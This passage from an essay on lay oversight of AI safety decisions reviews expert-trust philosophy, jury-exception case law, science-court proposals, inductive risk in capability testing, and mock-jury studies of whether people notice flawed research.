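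Yet in 2010 about half of Americans did not believe that most scientists thought global warming was happening. Anderson concludes that people can judge trustworthiness but often aren't inclined to. She blames misleading news reports, political segregation and people's tendency to judge experts by whether their conclusions suit their own values. In one experiment she cites, people read about authors with strong academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%. A panel that distrusts technology companies or resents regulation might judge AI experts the same way.

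The climate case was also an easy one for Anderson's method, because thousands of scientists had studied the question for decades and largely agreed. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus exists. A panel deciding about a new model may never have a consensus to rely on, because the model will be replaced before researchers can produce a large body of independent work on it.

Her other criteria are also less useful here. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer, so a strict rule about conflicts of interest would exclude most of the expertise. She counts it against researchers if they refuse to share data "for no good reason", but a developer can often give a good reason, such as security, and the panel cannot easily tell when it is an excuse. Her test of whether each side answers the other is the least affected. A panel could use it in any hearing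 where both sides had access to the same evidence.

### Replacing the lay jury

Some lawyers conclude that if jurors cannot judge the evidence and have poor grounds for choosing between experts, other people should decide. The leading case began when two American electronics companies, Zenith and National Union Electric, accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring to take over their market. The plaintiffs demanded a jury, and fourteen of the defendants asked the court to refuse because the case was too large and complex. The trial court rejected the defendants' request in *Zenith Radio Corp. v. Matsushita Elec. Indus. Co.* (1979).

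The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that ruling in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (1980). The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to a jury in many civil cases, but the Fifth guarantees due process. The court reasoned that the parties have no assurance of a reasonably correct verdict if the jury cannot understand the evidence or the law, so the right to due process could outweigh the right to a jury in exceptional cases. Loo defended such exceptions on similar grounds in *A Rationale for an Exception to the Seventh Amendment Right* (1981).

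Lawyers also argued about whether history supported an exception for complex cases. *Presenting Technical Material to a Jury* describes two reviews that lawyers commissioned on the question. A professor hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers in the Zenith case found no good historical basis for denying a jury on grounds of complexity. Lord Devlin, hired by IBM's lawyers in a separate antitrust case, found the opposite. A judge deciding whether jurors could choose between experts therefore had to choose between these two, and each had reached the conclusion that suited his client.

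The law professor Kevin Frazier applies the 1980 decision to AI in The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*. The court had named three signs of extraordinary complexity: the size of the case, the difficulty of its concepts and the difficulty of separating its issues. Frazier expects AI cases to show all three. In one early libel suit, for example, OpenAI pointed out that its models sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false information. He thinks it is hard to establish why they do so and whether anyone can prevent it. Few courts have formally adopted the exception, as he acknowledges, but none has overturned it.

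Frazier proposes special juries of people with relevant knowledge, so that judges don't decide these cases alone. In 1394, one such jury, made up of cooks and fishmongers, tried a man accused of selling bad food, and in 1663 a jury of booksellers and printers heard a libel case. New York and South Carolina used special juries in commercial cases into the nineteenth century. A Delaware statute of 1987 still lets state judges order one in a complex civil case if either party asks.

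But somebody has to select the specialists. In Delaware, a judge without scientific training may have to decide whether a case needs them and what should qualify them. Judges do not seem well prepared for this. They already screen expert witnesses before trial, and Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, argues that many ignore the scientific part of that task. If the judge asks experts for advice, someone has to choose those experts, which is Hardwig's problem again. A lay decision about whom to trust would still determine the result, but it would be made before the trial, when the public would see less of it.

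Selection would be especially hard in AI, because many people who understand the most capable models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or campaign against one. The cooks and fishmongers of 1394 posed a similar problem, since they could recognise bad food but might also have wanted to protect their trade or punish a rival. AI safety evidence also covers several fields. A specialist in how models represent information internally would be a layperson on viruses, so even a jury of specialists would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

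The case for special juries also depends on ordinary juries doing badly, but they did not do badly in most of the difficult trials Lempert examined. A special jury might still be worthwhile for a narrow question within one field, provided both sides could challenge its members and the court published its reasons for choosing them.

### When the advocate is an AI system

Goldman and Anderson had human experts in mind, but a company could now have an AI system argue its case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes,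 and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI system.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject, and the AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

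The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12.

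Listeners were also poor judges of honesty. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This counts against the view that lay people can recognise a trustworthy speaker from the conversation alone. Goldman already considered quick, full answers a weak sign of expertise, and they give a panel almost no information when an AI system can produce them instantly on either side of a question.

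Unlike panel members at a safety hearing, listeners in the experiments decided alone, about policies, and heard nobody argue the other side. They also knew nothing about their partner's employer, qualifications or past accuracy, so the results don't show how well people would judge if they had that information. When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A panel that voted at the end of a hearing would decide while the effect was still strong.

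## The view that experts should settle the facts and lay people the acceptable risk

Under the first two views, the twelve panelists have to decide whether the company's evidence is sound, either by following the argument or by picking an expert to trust. Under the third, experts would establish what the model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and the panel or an elected body would decide whether the public should bear that risk.

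The best-known plan for dividing decisions this way is the *science court*, a proposed hearing in which scientist-judges listen to opposing experts and then rule on the disputed facts.

### Kantrowitz's proposal

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz published this idea in 1967. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, explains that Kantrowitz was worried about "mixed decisions", in which a government must act on unsettled science and make a moral or political choice at the same time. Governments usually asked advisory committees for help, but he thought their members often had preconceived ideas and lacked public accountability. He wanted to separate scientific questions from political ones and judges from advocates, and to publish the findings. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges to his proposal.

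The sociologist Allan Mazur independently had much the same idea. His early example, which he quotes in *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), was that scientists could judge whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers in a population, but had "no special wisdom" about how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity.

A task force under President Ford, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member, turned the idea into a procedure in 1976:

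1. The court chooses advocates from among the groups that want to argue each side.
2. Each side states the facts it considers relevant, and a neutral referee runs the proceedings. Any statement that the other side does not challenge counts as agreed.
3. The advocates argue over the remaining statements in public and cross-examine each other.
4. The judges publish a report that lists the agreed statements, their rulings on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody can yet answer.
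5. Elected bodies decide what to do. The report has no legal force.

The task force had "no illusions" that the procedure would arrive at the truth, but hoped to supply "defensible, credible, technical bases for urgent policy decisions" (quoted in Field 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*).

The task force wanted the judges to be established experts from adjacent fields who did no research on the disputed question. Kantrowitz reasoned that people who know a subject deeply tend to have made up their minds about it, while people without such opinions tend to know too little. For the dispute over malicious code, the judges might be a statistician, an engineer who certifies aircraft software and a specialist in network security. Because the judges would not have been lay people, we would have learned little about juries from a successful science court. The physicist Barry Casper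 objected at the time that the task force had merely assumed that the usual decision makers could not weigh scientific facts properly.

Other critics feared that the court's rulings would stifle dissent among scientists. The name, which a journalist had coined in a mocking article, added to this fear, and Mazur thought it suggested a return to the age of Galileo's trial. Even so, about 250 people attended a public meeting on the plan in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed an experiment. Jimmy Carter became president that month. His administration had other priorities, and the federal experiment never took place.

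### The Minnesota power line

A state governor made the one serious attempt to convene a science court. Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not*, a news report of November 1978, describes the dispute behind it. Two electricity cooperatives wanted to build a high-voltage line across 172 miles of western Minnesota. Federal agencies refused to let it follow the interstate highways because it would be unsightly there, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The cooperatives then proposed routes that ran diagonally across farmers' fields. According to the magazine Rain, the farmers at first stopped the line by persuading county commissioners to refuse zoning approval, but a new law gave the state the final say over routes.

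Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. His staff thought the farmers had three complaints: the compensation was too low, the cooperatives had not followed the law in choosing the route, and the line might harm people's health. They left compensation and procedure to the courts and the legislature. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the question of health and safety, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation said they were willing to pay for it.

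A mediator then tried to get the two sides to agree on terms. The cooperatives accepted the governor's plan for the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted the court to examine whether anyone needed the line, what other routes were possible, whether the cooperatives should be able to force landowners to sell, and how the line would affect farming. They also wanted the governor to be the judge. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

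Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed farmers in the protest and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The farmers talked about it partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, let them raise it, and partly because an uncertain threat to health helps a protest movement to recruit. They objected most to losing land without their consent for a public need that they doubted. Casper soon took the farmers' side, running against Perpich's ticket in the 1978 Democratic primary with Alice Tripp, a protesting farmer. *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp 1980) reports that they won 20% of the vote. But most of the terms that the farmers demanded for the court had nothing to do with health, which supports his account.

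Kantrowitz replied that a science court could have taken up the wider issues as long as it ruled only on their factual basis. It might, for example, have examined forecasts of electricity demand. He also thought that the governor lacked the power to make people take part.

Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, used the Minnesota case to test the assumptions behind the proposal. He concluded that a science court could help when scientists disagree among themselves about a narrow regulatory question, but that it is no longer an effective way to resolve a conflict once the public has joined in. Kantrowitz had designed it for such public conflicts. Two of the plan's assumptions were false in Minnesota: that a ruling on the disputed facts would remove much of the quarrel, and that both sides would accept someone else's choice of which facts to dispute.

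A hearing on an AI model could fail for the same reasons. A panel of experts might rule correctly that a model cannot help attackers write malicious code, but the ruling would not address the objection of people who don't want a private company taking such risks without asking them.

### Hearings that did take place

In the spring of 1977, American energy officials used a similar procedure to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for its weaknesses, and a panel scored it. This was an easier test than Minnesota because the public was not involved, most of the panel were fusion specialists, and officials could order people to take part. The organiser was generally pleased, although he said that some critics did not take the job seriously enough. Others behaved as good scientists should, though lawyers may not, and changed sides when an advocate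 produced convincing evidence.

Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, describes a hearing on a question that did matter to the public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked three scientists to act as judges on the safety of aspartame, an artificial sweetener. The judges were good at finding where the experts disagreed. They called for more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumours, but the FDA approved it for certain uses without waiting for them.

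Jasanoff contrasts this with the FDA's review of sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions. That expert panel went beyond the science. It first recommended warning labels, then held a public meeting with consumer groups and the food industry and decided that labels would not protect everyone. It advised banning some uses, including on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed, and few people objected. Jasanoff takes the two cases as evidence that negotiation works better than a trial, but two cases can't establish that, especially as the sulfites panel already had reports of deaths, while the aspartame judges had an open question about tumours.

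Mazur tried out the first stage of a science court in a dispute over power lines in New York State (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981, *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*). Andrew Marino and Robert Becker thought that the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous, and four other experts did not. Mazur acted as referee and passed written statements between the two sides.

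Marino and Becker's first list included the claim that nobody could show the fields' likely biological effects to be harmless. Their opponents complained that this claim was impossible to refute. In the second list, Marino and Becker predicted that people who lived with the fields for as little as five years would differ from others in growth, stress, behaviour, and heart and nervous system function, and they named ways to measure each. Two of the four opponents could now simply say that they disagreed. Another misunderstanding was cleared up when one of the four denied ever having held a view that Marino and Becker had attributed to him. The two sides had hardly ever dealt with each other directly in three years of dispute.

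Kantrowitz ran a few similar hearings at universities, on subjects such as the chemical leak at Love Canal in New York State. Looking back on all these trials, Mazur thought it had been easy to separate factual questions from policy. The experts had also disagreed about fewer facts than anyone expected. Existing evidence could not settle any of the disagreements that remained, so Mazur concluded, to his surprise, that a science court does not need judges. He would keep only the referee, who would help the two sides write one list of facts they accept and another of facts they dispute.

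These were small exercises run by people who favoured the idea, and Marino and Becker co-wrote the account of the New York dispute after taking part in it. Still, the two lists could be valuable to a lay panel, because the twelve panelists might be able to concentrate on half a dozen statements if the company and its critic had first agreed on the rest.

Getting both sides to take part would be harder. In Mazur's experience, the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, and the side winning it had to be pushed into one. In New York, the experts who considered the lines safe refused to go on to a debate, and one said it might give Marino's arguments a scientific credibility they did not deserve. A company free to release its model has the same reason to refuse. Field doubts that a referee without judges would be enough, because people who benefit from the status quo seldom bargain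 unless they might lose something. A panel with the power to withhold approval would give the company something to lose, and so a reason to take part.

### How much evidence is enough

Mazur and colleagues also describe the difficulty of proving that something is harmless. If someone claims that apple juice is harmful, a science court could reject the claim outright only with evidence that apple juice has no effect on any conceivable illness, and nobody could ever collect that much evidence. The juice's defenders can say only that they looked for harm and found none. A company that reports "no dangerous capability found" in an AI system is in the same position, so somebody has to decide how much testing is enough.

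The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the decision to accept a hypothesis can't be purely scientific. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If the argument is right, experts can't leave all the value judgments to lay people, because they have to make some themselves to settle the facts.

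Suppose testers give a model 200 attack tasks. Assume that a safe model completes 1% of such tasks on average, a dangerous one completes 3%, and the result of one task does not affect another. The testers need a rule for when to report a danger, and any rule will sometimes be wrong:

| Tasks completed before testers report a danger | Safe models wrongly flagged | Dangerous models wrongly passed |
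|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 6% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 15% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 28% |

A model that completed four tasks would fail under the first two rules, but under the third the testers would write "no dangerous capability found". No fact about the model determines which rule is right. If half of all models are dangerous, people who think passing a dangerous model is as bad as failing a safe one should choose the second rule, while people who think it is five times as bad should choose the first.

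Scientists often follow a convention that points to the third rule. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, explains that researchers usually accept an effect as real only if chance alone would produce such a result no more than 5% of the time. This convention limits false discoveries but does not directly protect against missing a real effect. In this example, testers who followed it would pass more than a quarter of dangerous models. Cranor compares the 5% standard to proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, a much stricter standard than courts apply when deciding whether a product injured someone.

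Defenders of the division between facts and values reply that experts don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others choose the threshold. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the cost of releasing a dangerous model and *R* the cost of refusing a safe one, a panel should refuse when

*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *D*).

A panel that considers a dangerous release 99 times as bad as a needless refusal should refuse whenever the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds 1%. If it considers the release only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. At a probability of 3%, the first panel would refuse and the second would approve, even if both understood the evidence. Comparing how bad the two errors are requires no technical training, so under the third view, lay people should decide questions of this kind.

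Rudner's answer to this reply was that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the claim that 3% is the right figure, and that claim could also be wrong. The point matters in practice because testers make many choices before they have any figure to report. Suppose the model completed two tasks outright, and on three others it wrote code that worked after a tester corrected one line. The model passes under every rule in the table if the testers count two successes, but fails under every rule if they count five. Cranor found the same difficulty in cancer research, where experts disagree even about which growths in a laboratory animal to count as tumours.

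The testers could report both counts and let the panel choose, which would work for one such decision but not for hundreds. Cranor thinks that a risk assessment without any such judgments would be nearly unintelligible to all but a few experts. Someone has to simplify it for everybody else, and that person will make some of those judgments in the process. Douglas, in *The Rightful Place of Science*, argues that science and democracy can serve each other well only if scientists understand where values belong in their work.

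Mazur and colleagues think that critics ask for more separation of facts and values than is needed. Values do no harm in a statement of fact if all sides share them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision. It is enough to remove the blatant ones, which lead supporters and opponents of a policy to find different facts. Kantrowitz (1995) took a similar view in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, where he wrote, "You can better separate facts and values if you try." He was answering a 1993 report, issued under Vice President Gore, that dismissed the science court out of doubt that anyone could separate science from policy.

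This seems right, but the choice between two successes and five is not subtle, and a company and its critic would probably make it differently. They would find it much easier to agree on a counting rule before the test than after it, when both know which rule helps them. A panel could ask for that rule and a table of error rates like the one above in advance, and choose the threshold itself before it sees the result. The experts would still make many smaller judgments, but the panel could see the ones most likely to change the verdict.

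Cranor also objects that if a science court reports that nobody has enough evidence to call a chemical a human carcinogen, the public could easily take this to mean that the chemical is safe, even if animal studies had given good reason for caution. Under many of the laws that Cranor discusses, a chemical stays on sale until an agency shows that it is risky, so an inconclusive report favours the manufacturer. In a safety case, where the developer has to show that its model is safe, an inconclusive report would count against release. The choice of who bears the burden of proof is therefore not a technical one, and it may matter more than the threshold.

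Cranor wrote about toxic substances and left others to judge how far his argument extends. He expected it to apply where the science is new and uncertain, where the consequences of error differ from those in ordinary research, and where the speed of decisions matters. AI safety testing meets all three conditions.

### Later proposals

The division between facts and values outlasted the science court. The Redbook, an influential 1983 report on risk by the US National Research Council, warned that a risk assessment could lose credibility if people saw that policy considerations had affected it (Shrader-Frechette 1995). Lawyers also borrowed the idea of the scientist-judge. In 1981 William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg proposed that juries of college graduates or tribunals of experts should hear complex federal cases, and at the end of the 1980s Troyen Brennan proposed a panel of experts for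 disputes over hazardous substances. Neither plan attracted as much interest as Kantrowitz's had.

Jurs proposed a federal Court of Scientific Jurisdiction. Since 1993, American federal judges have had to assess for themselves whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony, and Jurs cites studies in which judges struggled with basic scientific concepts. His court would take cases that depend on new or complex science, especially when other courts are likely to face the same question. Its judges would have experience in science or engineering and would hear cases in their own or a related field. A lawsuit over whether an AI company's safeguards worked as the company claimed might well qualify.

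Unlike Kantrowitz's judges, these would conduct whole trials instead of reporting on the facts and leaving the decision to elected bodies. Jurs points out that a permanent court would be more accountable than a temporary panel, because higher courts could review its rulings and scientists could criticise its published opinions. He also cites the success of specialised courts in other fields. A study of the first five years of the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, found that it had made patent law more uniform and easier to apply. This suggests that a specialised court can make rulings more consistent, but those rulings could still be wrong about the science.

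In *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, an essay prompted by the Covid pandemic, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court in which randomly selected citizens replace the scientist-judges. Competing experts would argue and cross-examine each other, and the citizens would then recommend a policy, such as whether to close schools. Pamuk expects cross-examination to expose the value judgments hidden in each expert's advice, which would partly answer the objection from inductive risk. She lists artificial intelligence among the subjects on which societies will need this kind of open disagreement.

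Pamuk's court would also have suited the Minnesota farmers better, since it could have considered whether anyone needed the power line. But it leaves lay people to judge the disputed facts. Her jurors could not sensibly recommend whether to release an AI model without deciding whose estimate of the danger to believe, and they would have to notice any flaws in the study behind that estimate.

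## Whether lay people notice flawed research

Psychologists have tested whether jurors notice flawed research by running *mock jury experiments*, in which volunteers decide a simulated case whose evidence the researchers vary. One group reads an expert's account of a sound study, and another reads the same account with a single flaw added that nobody mentions. If jurors notice the flaw, the second group should trust the account less than the first.

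The three views imply different results. If lay people can judge technical claims themselves, they should trust a badly designed study less after reading a plain description of it, or at least after a critic has explained its flaws. If they can only choose whom to trust, the expert's credentials should matter more to them than the study's design. The case for a science court also requires evidence that trained people do better than jurors.

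### Experiments with planted flaws

McAuliff, Kovera and Nuñez ran one of these experiments in 2009. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, describe how it worked. The participants were members of the public who could have served on a jury. They read about a lawsuit over sexual harassment at work, in which the plaintiff's expert described a study of how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. In the sound version, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, chosen at random, and a woman who didn't know which ones a man had seen then interviewed him. Other participants read one of three flawed versions:

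- **Missing control group.** Every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so there was nobody to compare them with.
- **Confound**, meaning a second difference between the compared groups that could explain the result. One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest, so the men may have been reacting to the interviewer.
- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, and her expectations could have affected how she treated him.

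Participants rated the evidence and the expert lower when the control group was missing. The confound and the biased interviewer did not reliably change their ratings, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts. Kovera's later overview, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise in this research, which seems to conflict with those ratings.

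McAuliff and Duckworth tested the same flaws with 223 residents of southern California, who read about a criminal case. A ten-year-old girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and a psychologist for the defence described an experiment with 200 children of her age. Each child had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it. Half were asked neutral questions, and half were asked suggestive questions containing misleading information. In the version with a confound, the neutral questions all concerned central details, such as what the medical student did, and the suggestive ones all concerned minor details, such as how the room looked. The second group might therefore have remembered less accurately just because minor details are harder to remember. Again, only the missing control group reliably lowered the ratings, and the verdicts stayed the same.

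Most participants had understood the relevant facts. In a quiz afterwards, 86% of those who read the version with the confound correctly said that only the children who heard suggestive questions had answered questions about minor details. Of those who read about a biased research assistant, 90% knew that she had been aware of the expected findings. Yet participants apparently did not see how these facts could have produced the result. People can therefore pass a test of understanding and still have little sensitivity to the quality of research.

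Participants may have been slightly sensitive to these two flaws. The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Ratings for these two flawed versions also did not differ reliably from ratings for the version missing a control group.

Jurors don't always notice a missing control group. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only people who enjoy thinking hard about problems gave a lower rating to a study without one. In another experiment, by Levett and Kovera, jurors rated such a study lower only after an opposing expert had criticised the method, and even then the difference was marginal. However, Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group, which would be about seven people on a panel of twelve.

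A study with a control group and no confound can still be flawed if its test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure, or gives different results each time. Kovera's overview reports that jurors did not recognise either problem, even when a lawyer's cross-examination drew on the science. This is discouraging for a safety panel, because a critic who says that a company's tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous capability is alleging a measurement flaw.

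Lay people trust a study more when it has more participants. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) showed 180 lay people from ten countries short criminal cases. In each case, a lawyer defended the suspect by citing a study of false memories, and they rated their confidence in the research from 0 to 100. When the study had tested about 1,000 people instead of about 10, average confidence rose from 53 to 68 in one experiment and from 54 to 65 in another.

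But they paid no attention to whether the study repeated an earlier one (a replication) or combined the results of many (a meta-analysis), although both usually provide stronger evidence than a single new study. They also ignored *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data so that others can see whether they changed it to get a better result. Average confidence was 60 whether or not a study was preregistered. They had read a glossary explaining all the terms and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

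Participants may not have made much of a mistake by ignoring preregistration. Wiechert and colleagues point out that a vague plan offers little protection, and that preregistered findings in psychology have not necessarily proved easier to replicate. The sample-size result probably overstates how well lay people notice sample size, because each participant saw both 10 and 1,000, which are very far apart. A panel with only one safety report would have no second report to compare it with.

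### Ratings and verdicts

Sample size affected how much participants trusted the research but not how guilty they thought the suspect was. Although every study favoured the defence, participants who trusted the research more on average were not reliably less inclined to think the suspects guilty.

A study of how suggestive questions distort memory can make a witness's account less certain, but it can't establish whether that witness was wrong, so people might reasonably give more weight to the rest of the case. The same is true of the trial of the stepfather. These cases therefore don't quite show that people notice a weakness and then forget about it when they decide. A panel deciding whether a model is safe to release would depend much more directly on the quality of the tests.

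Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, used a case in which the science did decide the matter. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him colon cancer. One side's expert described a rat study with a control group, realistic doses and a peer-reviewed publication, while the other side's described a study with none of these. The two experts had similar credentials. The jurors were 192 students, in 32 juries of six.

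Half the juries heard lawyers question the experts only about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Before these students discussed the case, they rated the expert with the flawed study slightly more credible than the other expert (4.9 against 4.6 on a six-point scale). Yet their individual verdicts leaned towards the side with the sound study, averaging 15.3 on a scale from 1 to 22, where 11.5 is neutral. They seem to have preferred the better study without thinking less of the person who presented the worse one. The experiment can't show which of the flawed study's three weaknesses influenced them.

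Even with the two studies side by side, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound study supported, although half of the 32 had also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the other study. The other 19 juries chose the opposite verdict or could not agree within half an hour.

### When jurors rely on credentials

An earlier experiment with a PCB case tested what jurors do when they can't follow the evidence. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a trial. The plaintiff's expert always made the same argument, in either plain or technical language. Where the plain version mentioned liver disease, the technical version used "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis". He was also either an eminent professor with degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or a professor with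 a more ordinary career. The defence expert was eminent and hard to follow in every version.

| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, eminent | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, eminent | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

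The eminent expert was much more persuasive than the expert with modest credentials when the testimony was technical, but not when it was plain. With plain testimony, the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, though that difference could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors judge what an expert says when they can understand it and rely on credentials when they can't.

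The verdicts alone are weak support for this because the groups were small. The figures for technical testimony represent 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. If credentials had no effect, a gap at least that large in the eminent expert's favour would occur about 9% of the time, whereas the paper gives 0.1%. The jurors' estimates of the cause are stronger evidence, since they differed by 47 points.

Relying on credentials can be reasonable, since Goldman counted them as evidence, but the jurors in this experiment seem to have trusted them more than was justified. They put the chance that PCBs were to blame at 96%, even though an equally eminent expert had testified for the defence. The plaintiff's eminent expert also persuaded more people when he was harder to understand. If that holds for safety reports, a company with distinguished scientists would have little reason to write clearly.

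None of the testimony in this experiment contained a planted flaw, so the experiment shows what persuades jurors, not whether they can tell good evidence from bad. Complexity also doesn't always have this effect. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper had jurors decide a price-fixing case in which an expert used either a statistical model or a concrete comparison. They found that the complex testimony did not overpower the jurors.

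Jurors make even less consistent use of peer review. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, half the participants read that a prestigious journal had published the expert's study, and this did not raise their ratings of it. When the study lacked a control group, publication counted against the side that presented it. A 1999 experiment found that jurors trusted published research more, but a later one failed to repeat the result. Knowing that a study was published in a prestigious journal won't necessarily mislead a panel that has missed a confound, but it won't reliably help the panel notice the flaw either.

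### Flaws in unwelcome findings

People also look harder for flaws in research whose conclusions they dislike. Hans describes a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read detailed accounts of two studies, one that found that executions deter crime and one that did not. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, and the groups disagreed more after reading both. Law students and state judges also rated research higher when it matched their own views on the death penalty.

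Knowing more science does not remove this bias. In climate change research that Hans cites, people with greater scientific literacy were more biased in judging the evidence. They may be better at finding faults when they want to. A panelist who distrusts AI companies might therefore spot a real confound in a company's report and miss the same confound in a critic's. That panelist would be right about the company's report but would do badly on a measure of sensitivity to quality.

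Distrust of science seems to make people worse at understanding scientific evidence. Hans and colleagues gave mock jurors a case that depended on DNA from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. Jurors who worried more about the dangers of science understood the evidence less accurately, while faith in the promise of science made no difference.

### What real jurors do

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of what they decide. They usually read a summary or watch an hour of video, and in most of these experiments they decided alone. Real jurors might try harder, but they can't reread testimony as easily as McAuliff and Duckworth's participants could.

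For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials about what had made experts credible. They concluded that jurors judge both the expert and the content of the testimony, instead of relying on the expert's status alone. Interviews can show which considerations jurors remember and think important. But people don't always know what persuaded them, and few would tell a researcher that they had believed a witness because the witness was from a famous university.

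The recordings from Arizona avoid that problem. The state's courts had changed how juries work and wanted to know the effects, so the Arizona Supreme Court let Diamond and her colleagues film deliberations on condition that only the researchers saw the recordings. Jurors knew about the filming, and 95% agreed to take part, according to the American Bar Foundation (2007). Some may have behaved more carefully because of the camera.

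Few of these jurors' questions to experts were about credentials, which is strong evidence that the jurors did not simply defer to the most impressive witness. Diamond and Rose also report in *Juror Questions During Trial* that few jurors seemed to be trying to prove a point. Jurors also compared accounts to judge how plausible each was, which the researchers call cross-checking.

None of this shows that the jurors noticed flawed research. Nobody had planted a flaw in these trials, so there was no agreed list of mistakes to find. A jury could spend an hour on an expert's study, ask sensible questions about causes and still miss a confound. Participants in the experiments could likewise describe a flawed method accurately and not object to it. The recordings show that jurors made an effort and paid attention, but the experiments suggest that this is often not enough to notice flaws.

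### Judges, lawyers and scientists

Jurors' mistakes are a reason to replace them only if someone else would make fewer. Hans thinks judges are the right comparison, because a judge would decide the case if a jury didn't.

In 2000, Kovera and McAuliff asked judges whether they would let a jury hear an expert's study in a sexual harassment case. They used the same three flaws. McAuliff and Duckworth report the share of judges who would have admitted each version:

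| Version of the study | Judges who would admit it | Sensitivity (sound minus flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 17% | |
| Missing control group | 11% | 6 points |
| Confound | 17% | 0 points |
| Experimenter bias | 24% | −7 points |

None of these differences was statistically reliable, so the judges showed no clear ability to tell the sound study from the flawed ones. But the experiment may have missed such an ability, because judges would have excluded even the sound study five times in six, perhaps for legal reasons, which left little room for a flaw to lower the admission rate. In a later experiment described in Kovera's overview, judges were likely to admit the results of an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable.

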